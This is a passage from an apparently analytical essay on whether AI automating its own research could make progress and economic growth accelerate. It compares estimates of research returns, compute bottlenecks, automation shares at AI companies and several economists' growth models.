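| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

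Four of the five central estimates are above one, but SAT solvers are the only field whose whole range is above one. The fifth estimate, which is below one, is for the field with the best data.

The last column shows a shortcut that several later estimates also use. It works only if both growth rates have settled. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year while testing grew 23 percent, which gives a ratio of 2.4. But the fitted exponents imply that this growth in testing could eventually support only about 19 percent efficiency growth a year. Stockfish was improving much faster than it could sustain, partly because its efficiency jumped when its developers added a neural network in 2020, so the shortcut nearly triples the estimate.

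Forethought used these figures to put λ/β for AI software at about 1 to 4. It argued that they leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which might double the ratio, and new capabilities, which might double it again. It then cut its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made all past progress with a growing supply of chips. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range extends a factor of two either side of one.

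The most detailed recent calculation uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central values of λ/β are between 1.2 and 1.9, and that only one of the three 90 percent ranges lies entirely above one. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. A has to double about 8.5 times for progress to become ten times as fast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace, those doublings take about 17 months in total.

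Less than two months later, the solution to the same equation reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues expect λ/β to fall below one eventually, as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The figure of 17 months depends on the difference between λ and β, not just on their ratio. If both were half as large, λ/β would still be 1.39, but a tenfold speed-up would take 17 doublings and about 32 months. The two exponents are hard to measure separately. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily in the American productivity data from 1948 to 2014 that Erdil and colleagues consider the 67 yearly observations only as useful as about three for telling λ from β. They could not rule out that λ was zero. An estimate can therefore give fair evidence about whether progress would accelerate, but poor evidence about how soon.

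A loop slightly below the threshold could still sustain fast progress for years. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, A rises about 360-fold by the time progress is ten times as fast. With the chess program's exponents, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, progress would gradually slow down, but A would still rise 360-fold in about four years from the same starting pace.

Estimates of λ/β from past data may be too high for a fixed stock of chips. The transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, greatly improves large models but helps small ones much less. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as training runs keep growing. Capabilities would then reach a ceiling if the stock of chips were fixed. They add that researchers may have found algorithms for large training runs simply because they expected more chips. If the supply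 of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

### Whether experiments limit the researchers

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A million extra researchers might add little if they all had to wait for the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power for experiments.

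If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above one, the condition for acceleration is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly one, λ multiplied by labour's share of research costs has to exceed β. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, that share would have to be above 72 percent. If σ is below one, computing power sets a ceiling on research effort, and progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

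Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from the choices of four AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, then computing power and researchers must be good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 this way.

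They then measured experiments by how many training runs near the size of the leading models a company could afford. On this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

The same spending can support both results. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Use has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. But if the leading models now need 1,000 times as much computing power to train, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much as before, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. The price of an experiment has risen 100-fold while the number per researcher has fallen tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

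The disagreement is therefore about what researchers need, and the data are too weak to settle it. There are only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, falling to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

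Forethought offers two reasons why experiments might not be a serious bottleneck. First, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. This helps if experiments can stay the same size, but if they have to grow with the leading models, better algorithms improve both and the number of full-size experiments stays the same. Second, small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But a fixed ability to extrapolate gives only a one-time increase in the number of useful experiments. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to remove the bottleneck.

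Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some leading models. Ord's work on generation times shows that a minimum delay would rule out a singularity but not a large speed-up. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time.

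### Why AI has to become cheaper as well as more capable

The equation so far treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

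Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, instead divides research into many essential tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 9,000. If AI learns to do more tasks but its efficiency stays the same, the company has to spread the same chips over all of them. Total research effort can never exceed that of 10,000 people, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Efficiency gains raise this limit by letting the same chips do the work of more researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human researchers.

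If efficiency improves but capability does not, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. With σ at 0.5 and AI able to do 90 percent of tasks, research effort can reach at most 100 times what the same people could achieve alone, however cheap AI becomes.

These definitions differ from everyday usage. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, such as choosing which experiment to run, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency. His argument therefore shows only that being able to do more kinds of task is not enough to sustain acceleration, not that smarter AI cannot sustain it. He acknowledges that his model leaves out both the computing power that experiments need and the possibility of an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

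He compares each kind of progress with the growth of research effort. Each year, efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold and the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07, just above the threshold of one. The 95 percent range is 0.45 to 2.52.

No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining work. His result for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

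Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying all the inputs within plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49 percent of them, capability alone in 37 percent, efficiency alone in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

More usefully, he finds that uncertainty about efficiency growth matters more than all the other uncertainties combined. One source he uses puts this growth at 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance. Another finds that almost all the training efficiency gained from 2012 to 2023 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, which leaves about 9 percent a year. The ratio for efficiency would be 1.36 with the first figure and 0.10 with the second, instead of 1.07. The ratio also comes from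 dividing growth rates, the shortcut that nearly tripled the estimate for chess.

The capability estimate depends on the assumption that research tasks differ only in length. METR's tests consist of tasks whose results can be scored. A short decision about which question is worth studying may be harder for AI than a long programming job, and the estimate would not reflect this.

### How much each new model has to help

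Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a better AI model makes possible, without modelling the research tasks. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. A model trained with roughly 15 percent more computing power scores about one point higher, and they assume that a 15 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

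They also set λ/β at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. A 15 percent gain in efficiency then makes further ideas about 15 percent harder to find. A model that scores one point higher exactly offsets this if it raises research productivity by 15 percent, and progress accelerates if the increase is larger.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which corresponds to a loop strength of a little under 0.6. Reaching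 the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Over 16 points, that would be 2 to 4 percent per point. Engineers' work is also only part of research. If labour made up a third of research costs and AI did nothing for the rest, making engineers four times as productive would raise research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point. The survey behind the fourfold figure also accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16 points do not quite match.

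But an average over the whole period hides any recent increase. If the first eight points made engineers 1.4 times as productive and the next eight completed the fourfold gain, the effect would have risen from 4 percent per point to 14 percent, just short of the threshold. If the first eight points brought only a 1.25-fold gain, the effect would have risen to nearly 16 percent per point, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising, and Chan and colleagues expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold.

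The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. If progress is tenfold and research effort triples, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent per point, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough for acceleration. If progress is only 1.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 42 percent. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would make the return on it lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

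The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold in early 2026. It is a useful way to organise new measurements, but a better estimate of any input could change the result.

### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies have started to publish figures on how far they have automated their own research. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude, with only high-level human supervision, led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and had its own models rate how automated each was. It has published only the totals, so nobody outside can check which tasks AI leads.

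Other evidence points to rapid progress. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers did in 64 percent of the cases Anthropic compared, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6, released in September, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

The share of work that is automated measures how much work has moved from people to machines, not how much more research gets done. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and for free, and the staff moved to the remaining tasks, research effort would rise at most 1.8-fold with σ at 0.5. At 80 percent, the limit would be 25-fold. These are large gains in speed, but they would fade if the share stopped rising.

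In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even with complete automation, whether the loop is above the threshold would still depend on λ/β.

Early evidence suggests that extra AI effort can quickly run into diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Early gains by human contributors cost more, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent, but their returns fell much more slowly. This was one narrow task, and better agents may keep making progress for longer. Still, an AI that takes over the easiest part of a job can raise the share of work that is automated without being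 able to sustain progress.

The rate at which the share rises is more informative than its level. According to Anthropic's figures, the share of work not led by AI fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months. At that rate it would halve in a year, whereas Tadepalli's calculation from task lengths implies that it would fall by about 92 percent. Using Anthropic's rate in his formula lowers the ratio for capability from 3.45 to just under one. The comparison is rough, because it covers one company for five months and counts the work AI led, which may be less than it could have led. Still, it suggests that capability may be about as close to the threshold as efficiency is.

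## What the models imply for economic growth under AI

AI research could pass its threshold while the rest of the economy grows as before, since most work is not AI research. Forecasts from models of the whole economy vary widely. In one recent simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years, while in another the economy is growing by only 2.5 percent a year in 2075. Both include the same feedback, in which machines take over work, the extra output pays for research, and research improves the machines. The forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how well machines can replace people, how quickly they take over tasks, how fast ideas get harder to find, and how much investment rises.

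### A threshold at 13 percent automation

Davidson and colleagues apply their condition for networks of technologies to four areas: the production of goods and services, software research, chip research, and all other research. They multiply the share of each area's work that machines do by a weight and add the results. The weights are 1 for production, 1 for software research, 5 for chip research and about 0.48 for other research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the sum exceeds one.

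The four weights add up to 7.48, so the weighted sum reaches one when machines do 1/7.48, or about 13 percent, of the work in every area. If machines work only in software and chip research, the weights add up to 6 and the required share is about 17 percent. If they work only in chip research, it is 20 percent.

Chip research has such a large weight because β for chip density is only 0.2. With λ at 1, the weight is 1/β, or 5. The next table shows how the required automation changes with β for chips when the other weights stay the same.

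| β for chips | Weight | Automation needed in all four areas | In software and chip research only | In chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 29% | 50% | 100% |
| 3.1 | 0.32 | 36% | 76% | out of reach |

The value of 0.2 describes transistor density. A chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as useful to the economy, and further gains may become harder as transistors approach physical limits. Either problem would raise the effective β. The claim that automating a fifth of chip research is enough therefore deserves much less confidence than the claim that broad automation can reach the threshold well before automation is complete.

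In the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years, machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in the other areas, so the sum is 1 + 0.05 × 6.48, or 1.32. Software research alone contributes exactly 1, the threshold for explosive growth. The other areas raise the sum above it, and about three quarters of their contribution comes from chips. If β for chips were 1, the sum would still be 1.12. But the weight on software is also uncertain. If it were 0.83, the estimate of λ/β for the chess program, and β for chips were 1, the sum would be 0.95 and growth would not be explosive.

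The date at which a stock becomes infinite also depends on its initial growth rate, which the sum doesn't include. A single stock with a β of 1 and a loop strength of 1.32 becomes infinite in about six years if it starts by growing 51 percent a year, but in about 73 years if it starts at 4.2 percent. A forecast of six years is plausible only because AI software already improves several times faster than anything else in the economy.

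The weighted sum leaves out bottlenecks. It in effect sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at one, so automating 5 percent of tasks helps equally however plentiful machine work becomes. If σ is 0.5, unlimited machine work on 5 percent of tasks raises an area's output by at most 11 percent, even after the displaced workers move to other tasks. Once they reach that limit, these areas add nothing more to the loop, and the sum falls back to 1, the contribution from software. Fast enough automation would overcome this, but the forecast would then depend on the future pace of automation as well as the returns to research.

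### All cognitive work for 19 percent more output

Jones considers it quite possible that AI will raise the growth rate, but he expects essential human tasks to delay the gains. His central assumption is about substitution. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes one of his illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, taken to be half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19 percent.

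This number comes from the earlier formula for unlimited output of some tasks. If those tasks make up half of costs, output rises by a factor of 2 to the power σ/(1 − σ). A factor of 1.19 requires a σ of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor also attributes to Jones.

| σ | Gain from unlimited output of half of all inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 700% |

A value of 0.2 is low even compared with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, and the formula leaves displaced workers idle. The 19 percent figure therefore works better as an example of how strong a bottleneck can be than as a forecast.

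Bayesian Investor argues that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity, σ, rather than from his assumption that machines take over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The model only partly supports this. Once capital's share of income has settled, automation's contribution to growth equals its yearly pace divided by 1 − σ. With a pace of 2 percent and a σ of 0.2, that is 2.5 percentage points. Raising σ to 0.5 increases the contribution to 4 points, but doubling the pace instead increases it to 5. The disagreement is therefore also about whether AI is general enough to take over many kinds of work at once or will automate the remaining tasks as slowly as earlier machines did.

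The two simulations by Jones and Tonetti produce very different results. In the one based on private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. In the one based on the computer industry, income per person can already be infinite by then.

The computer-industry simulation has a loop strength of about 2, well above the 1.32 in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, yet its explosion takes about 40 years instead of six. One reason is that output starts out growing only 4.2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that a single stock with this loop strength and initial growth rate would become infinite in 23 years. Bottlenecks in their full model make the explosion take longer.

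The faster simulation is also sensitive to small revisions. In the March 2026 charts, the growth rates marked on its path were 4.2, 6.1 and 9.6 percent. In Jones's slides from May, they were 4.7, 7.3 and 13 percent, and the last income marked was 23.5 times the old trend, up from 7.4 times in the March charts. The slower simulation barely changed. Near an explosion, small differences in starting conditions compound quickly, so the exact dates are unreliable.

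### Machines that make machines

Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production from automating research, which forecasts often combine. If machines can do all production, they can build more of themselves, and growth rises dramatically even if people still do all the research. If machines do all research but people must still produce the goods, faster growth is possible but not certain, because ideas may get harder to find and research may not speed up in proportion to the number of machine researchers.

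The result for production depends on machines being able to substitute for workers and on people continuing to invest. It doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots are possible from the beginning but too expensive to use. As ordinary machines accumulate and technology improves, wages rise until a robot becomes cheaper than a worker, even if robots have not improved.

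Suppose a robot that can replace one worker takes 50 units of capital, and α is one third. In their model, firms start to build robots when the economy has more than 25 units of capital per worker. If capital per worker is 5 units today and grows by 2 percent a year, it will reach 25 in about 81 years. After that, extra capital can do the work of extra people, and growth accelerates as long as technology keeps improving. Cheaper robots would bring the date forward. The model gives good reason to think full automation is likely eventually, if machines can do every job at some cost, but little reason to expect it soon.

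In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered the combined effect of research and machines that build more machines. According to Samuel Hammond's critique for the Foundation for American Innovation, they found growth above 30 percent a year "hard to avoid" even with conservative assumptions. That growth requires an exponent of only 0.68 or higher on everything the economy can accumulate, including AI workers.

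The model of coupled capital and ideas gave the same threshold with the American estimate of λ/β, 0.32. Its loop strength was only 0.48 with α at one third. If AI workers can replace people and only land and natural resources remain fixed, with a 5 percent share, α is 0.95 and the loop strength is 6.4. The forecast changes, even though nothing about research has changed, because the economy can build workers as it builds machines.

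### Three objections to an explosion

Among other objections to this argument, Hammond expects the return on research (λ/β) to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless a major breakthrough prevents it. This could stop the explosion, but the fall would have to be large unless other bottlenecks also lowered α. With α at 0.95, growth would stop accelerating only if λ/β fell from the American estimate of 0.32 to 0.05 or below. With α at 0.7, a fall to just below 0.30 would be enough.

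He also doubts that increasing returns in one business carry over to the whole economy. His example is a pizzeria that reinvests its earnings in making pizza more efficiently. Customers eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza may not help in making hamburgers. This is a fair criticism of models with a single stock of ideas. It applies less to the model by Davidson and colleagues, which gives each area its own returns and links to the others, though the size of those links is still uncertain.

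The third objection is that consumption may limit growth, since people have only 24 hours a day in which to consume. Hammond argues that someone must eventually buy what is produced, so if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Trammell and Korinek examine a related question, whether people would keep saving enough as they became extremely rich. They find that the saving rate would fall quickly enough to stop the acceleration only if people's appetite for more consumption faded fast enough as they got richer. Hammond in effect assumes that it would. Nobody can test this at today's incomes, and a small group of owners who want to build a great deal could keep investment high even if most people were satisfied.

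Hammond expects AI to have large effects through a series of S-shaped improvements in different industries, which add up to a faster but temporary rise in growth. He finds it hard to imagine growth of 30 percent a year lasting. His forecast is compatible with most of the feedback in the explosive models, but it implies that the feedback loop stays below the threshold for explosive growth.

### How to get a forecast below one percent

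At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. In a reply, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Jones and Tonetti report both estimates.

These estimates come from a simple calculation, which *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces to Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy becomes about 0.1 percent more productive. The estimated effect of AI is the sum of the savings on every task that people will use it for.

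Suppose AI can help with 20 percent of work, people use it for 20 percent of that work, and it lowers costs there by about 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, or 26 percent. Since labour receives 60 percent of income, productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.7 percent. If AI can help with half of work, people use it for 60 percent of that work, and it lowers costs by 0.8 on the same scale, productivity rises by about 14 percent.

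These forecasts therefore depend on the pace and breadth of automation. The method includes no feedback, so it always produces a level effect. This is reasonable for forecasts of a few years, but we can't use it to predict whether growth will accelerate later, and a low estimate is not evidence that the feedback loop is weak.

Most forecasters expect something between these extremes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with a usual medium-run forecast of 2 percent. Most of the economists and AI company employees also expect substantial advances in AI by 2030, so they evidently expect those advances to take time to affect output.

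### Fast progress in a small part of the economy

AI could also improve explosively at some kinds of work while total output hardly changes. It tends to do best on well-defined problems whose answers people or computers can check easily. For example, a computer can test a program in seconds, and an AI can try again if the program fails. It takes much longer to find out whether a new drug is safe over ten years, or whether a reorganised hospital treats its patients better.

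Suppose software output, about 2 percent of the American total, doubles every year for ten years, reaching about 1,000 times its starting level. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods, is 0.5, total output rises by 2 percent over the decade, or 0.2 percent a year, and almost all of that gain comes in the first few years. If σ is one, the same progress raises total output by 15 percent, or 1.4 percent a year. Software engineers would see very rapid growth in their field in both cases, but with σ at 0.5 its effect would be hard to find in national statistics.

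This argument has an important gap, because it assumes that AI's progress in software won't spread to other tasks. Software's share of output measures only what software does now, and an AI that writes excellent software may also write programs that do accounting, design machines or run laboratories. Jones gives radiology as an example of a job where progress has been slow to spread. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, since reading scans is only one part of their work.

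Growth can also be confined to the production of machines. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which robots can build robots but cannot fully replace people in making consumer goods. If the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, and each 1 percent increase in machines raises the output of consumer goods by a third of a percent, consumption grows by 10 percent a year. If machines are a poorer substitute for people, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one, consumption eventually grows only as fast as workers become more productive. Investment in such an economy could grow explosively while most households noticed little change.

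Even a large contribution from AI might not raise the growth rate. American income per person stayed on its steady trend through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same for a while. If growth would have fallen to 1.5 percent without AI but stays at 2 percent with it, AI accounts for a quarter of growth even though the growth rate hasn't changed.

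Some gains also never appear in output. Conversable Economist gives the example of longer, healthier lives, which might matter more to people than any effect of AI on economic growth.

### What the economic data show so far

IP Carrier's *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) reports on Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives in four countries. About 70 percent of the firms use AI, but more than 80 percent report no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. More than two thirds of the executives regularly use AI themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

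Those hours help explain the result. If AI doubles a person's speed for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, that person gets about 4 percent more done, which a firm would struggle to notice among everything else that changes in three years. Executives' impressions are also a poor measure of productivity, and a firm that uses AI may use it for very few tasks.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of the work people do in America, and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of the total. With cost savings of 0.3 to 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, the simple calculation gives a total productivity gain of only 0.3 to 0.4 percent, which is smaller than ordinary fluctuations in the economy. Analysts still disagree about whether AI had much to do with the rise in American productivity growth in 2025.

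Both modest and extreme forecasts predict the small effect that AI has had so far. In the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues simulate, output differs by only a few tenths of a percent before mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Current data rule out an economy-wide growth explosion that has already begun, but they provide little evidence about whether one might begin in a few years.

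AI companies' accounts could provide an earlier test of the link from income to investment. If a company's revenue doubles and it then doubles its spending on computing power, this link has an elasticity of one. But investors may pay for the chips long before customers do. A company with $10 billion in revenue that commits $50 billion to computing is relying on outside money, so its spending reflects what investors expect AI to earn rather than what it has already earned. The feedback can run quickly under these conditions, but it weakens if revenue fails to catch up and investors lose confidence. To measure the link, economists would need to separate spending funded by earnings from spending funded by new investors or debt.

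### Reading one forecast link by link

The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues are a good illustration of how to read a growth forecast because the paper clearly states which variables respond to which others. In January 2030, American output is growing by 2.4 percent a year in the modest scenario, 5.4 percent in the substantial one and 15.4 percent in the extreme one, compared with 2 percent without AI.

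The last figure looks like the start of a growth explosion, especially since Korinek also co-wrote the paper in which a singularity occurs within six years. We can check whether it is one by listing the links that a feedback loop would need.

| Link | How the model treats it |
|---|---|
| More output pays for more research | responds, because research receives a share of output |
| More research improves technology in general | responds, with ideas getting harder to find |
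| Higher returns attract more capital | responds, with an elasticity of 3 |
| More research improves AI | fixed by the scenario |
| More output speeds up the use of AI | fixed by the scenario |
| More output increases the number of workers | fixed, with growth of 0.33% a year |

In the extreme scenario, the share of work that AI performs rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent at the start of 2030. This path is assumed and does not depend on output growth. The share cannot exceed 62 percent, because the model lets AI perform only cognitive work, so growth from this source must slow once most of that work is automated, unless AI keeps getting much better at each task. The 15.4 percent growth rate therefore mostly reflects a rapid move to a much higher level of output, not a lasting increase in growth.

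Growth in the capital stock makes this effect larger. In the extreme scenario, the yearly return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, and the capital stock becomes 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. This adds more to output than the 13 percent rise in productivity does. Korinek and colleagues chose a larger increase in capital than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, because companies can finance computing power on world markets and build it in a year or two. If chip factories or power stations delayed that investment, growth in 2030 would be lower even with the same AI.

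The elasticity of substitution (σ) also matters. Output in this scenario is 32 percent higher than without AI, although AI does only about half of all cognitive work. In an illustration by Jones, who is an author of both papers, AI does all cognitive work without limit and output rises by 19 percent. The scenario sets σ at 0.5 instead of the illustration's 0.2, lets the capital stock grow, and allows many displaced workers to find other jobs, though nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030.

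The feedback through research, by contrast, is weak. The extra output raises research spending by 32 percent, but this adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, because research takes time to accumulate. Even if the extra spending continued for decades, it would raise the stock by only about 10 percent. In this model, 1 percent more research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 0.35 percent. Once capital has adjusted, output rises by about the same percentage, so the loop strength is about 0.35, far below the threshold.

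Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce a singularity because it leaves out the link from research to better AI, and that its research effects are probably too small as a result. The strengths of separate feedback paths add up, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. The other paths total 0.35. If 1 percent more output paid for AI progress that eventually raised output by another 0.3 percent, the total would be 0.65, and the feedback would nearly triple the long-run effect of any initial gain without making growth accelerate. Growth would accelerate if that AI progress raised output by more than 0.65 percent. The scenarios include no estimate of this number, so even the one with 15.4 percent growth is no evidence about which side of the threshold the economy is on.
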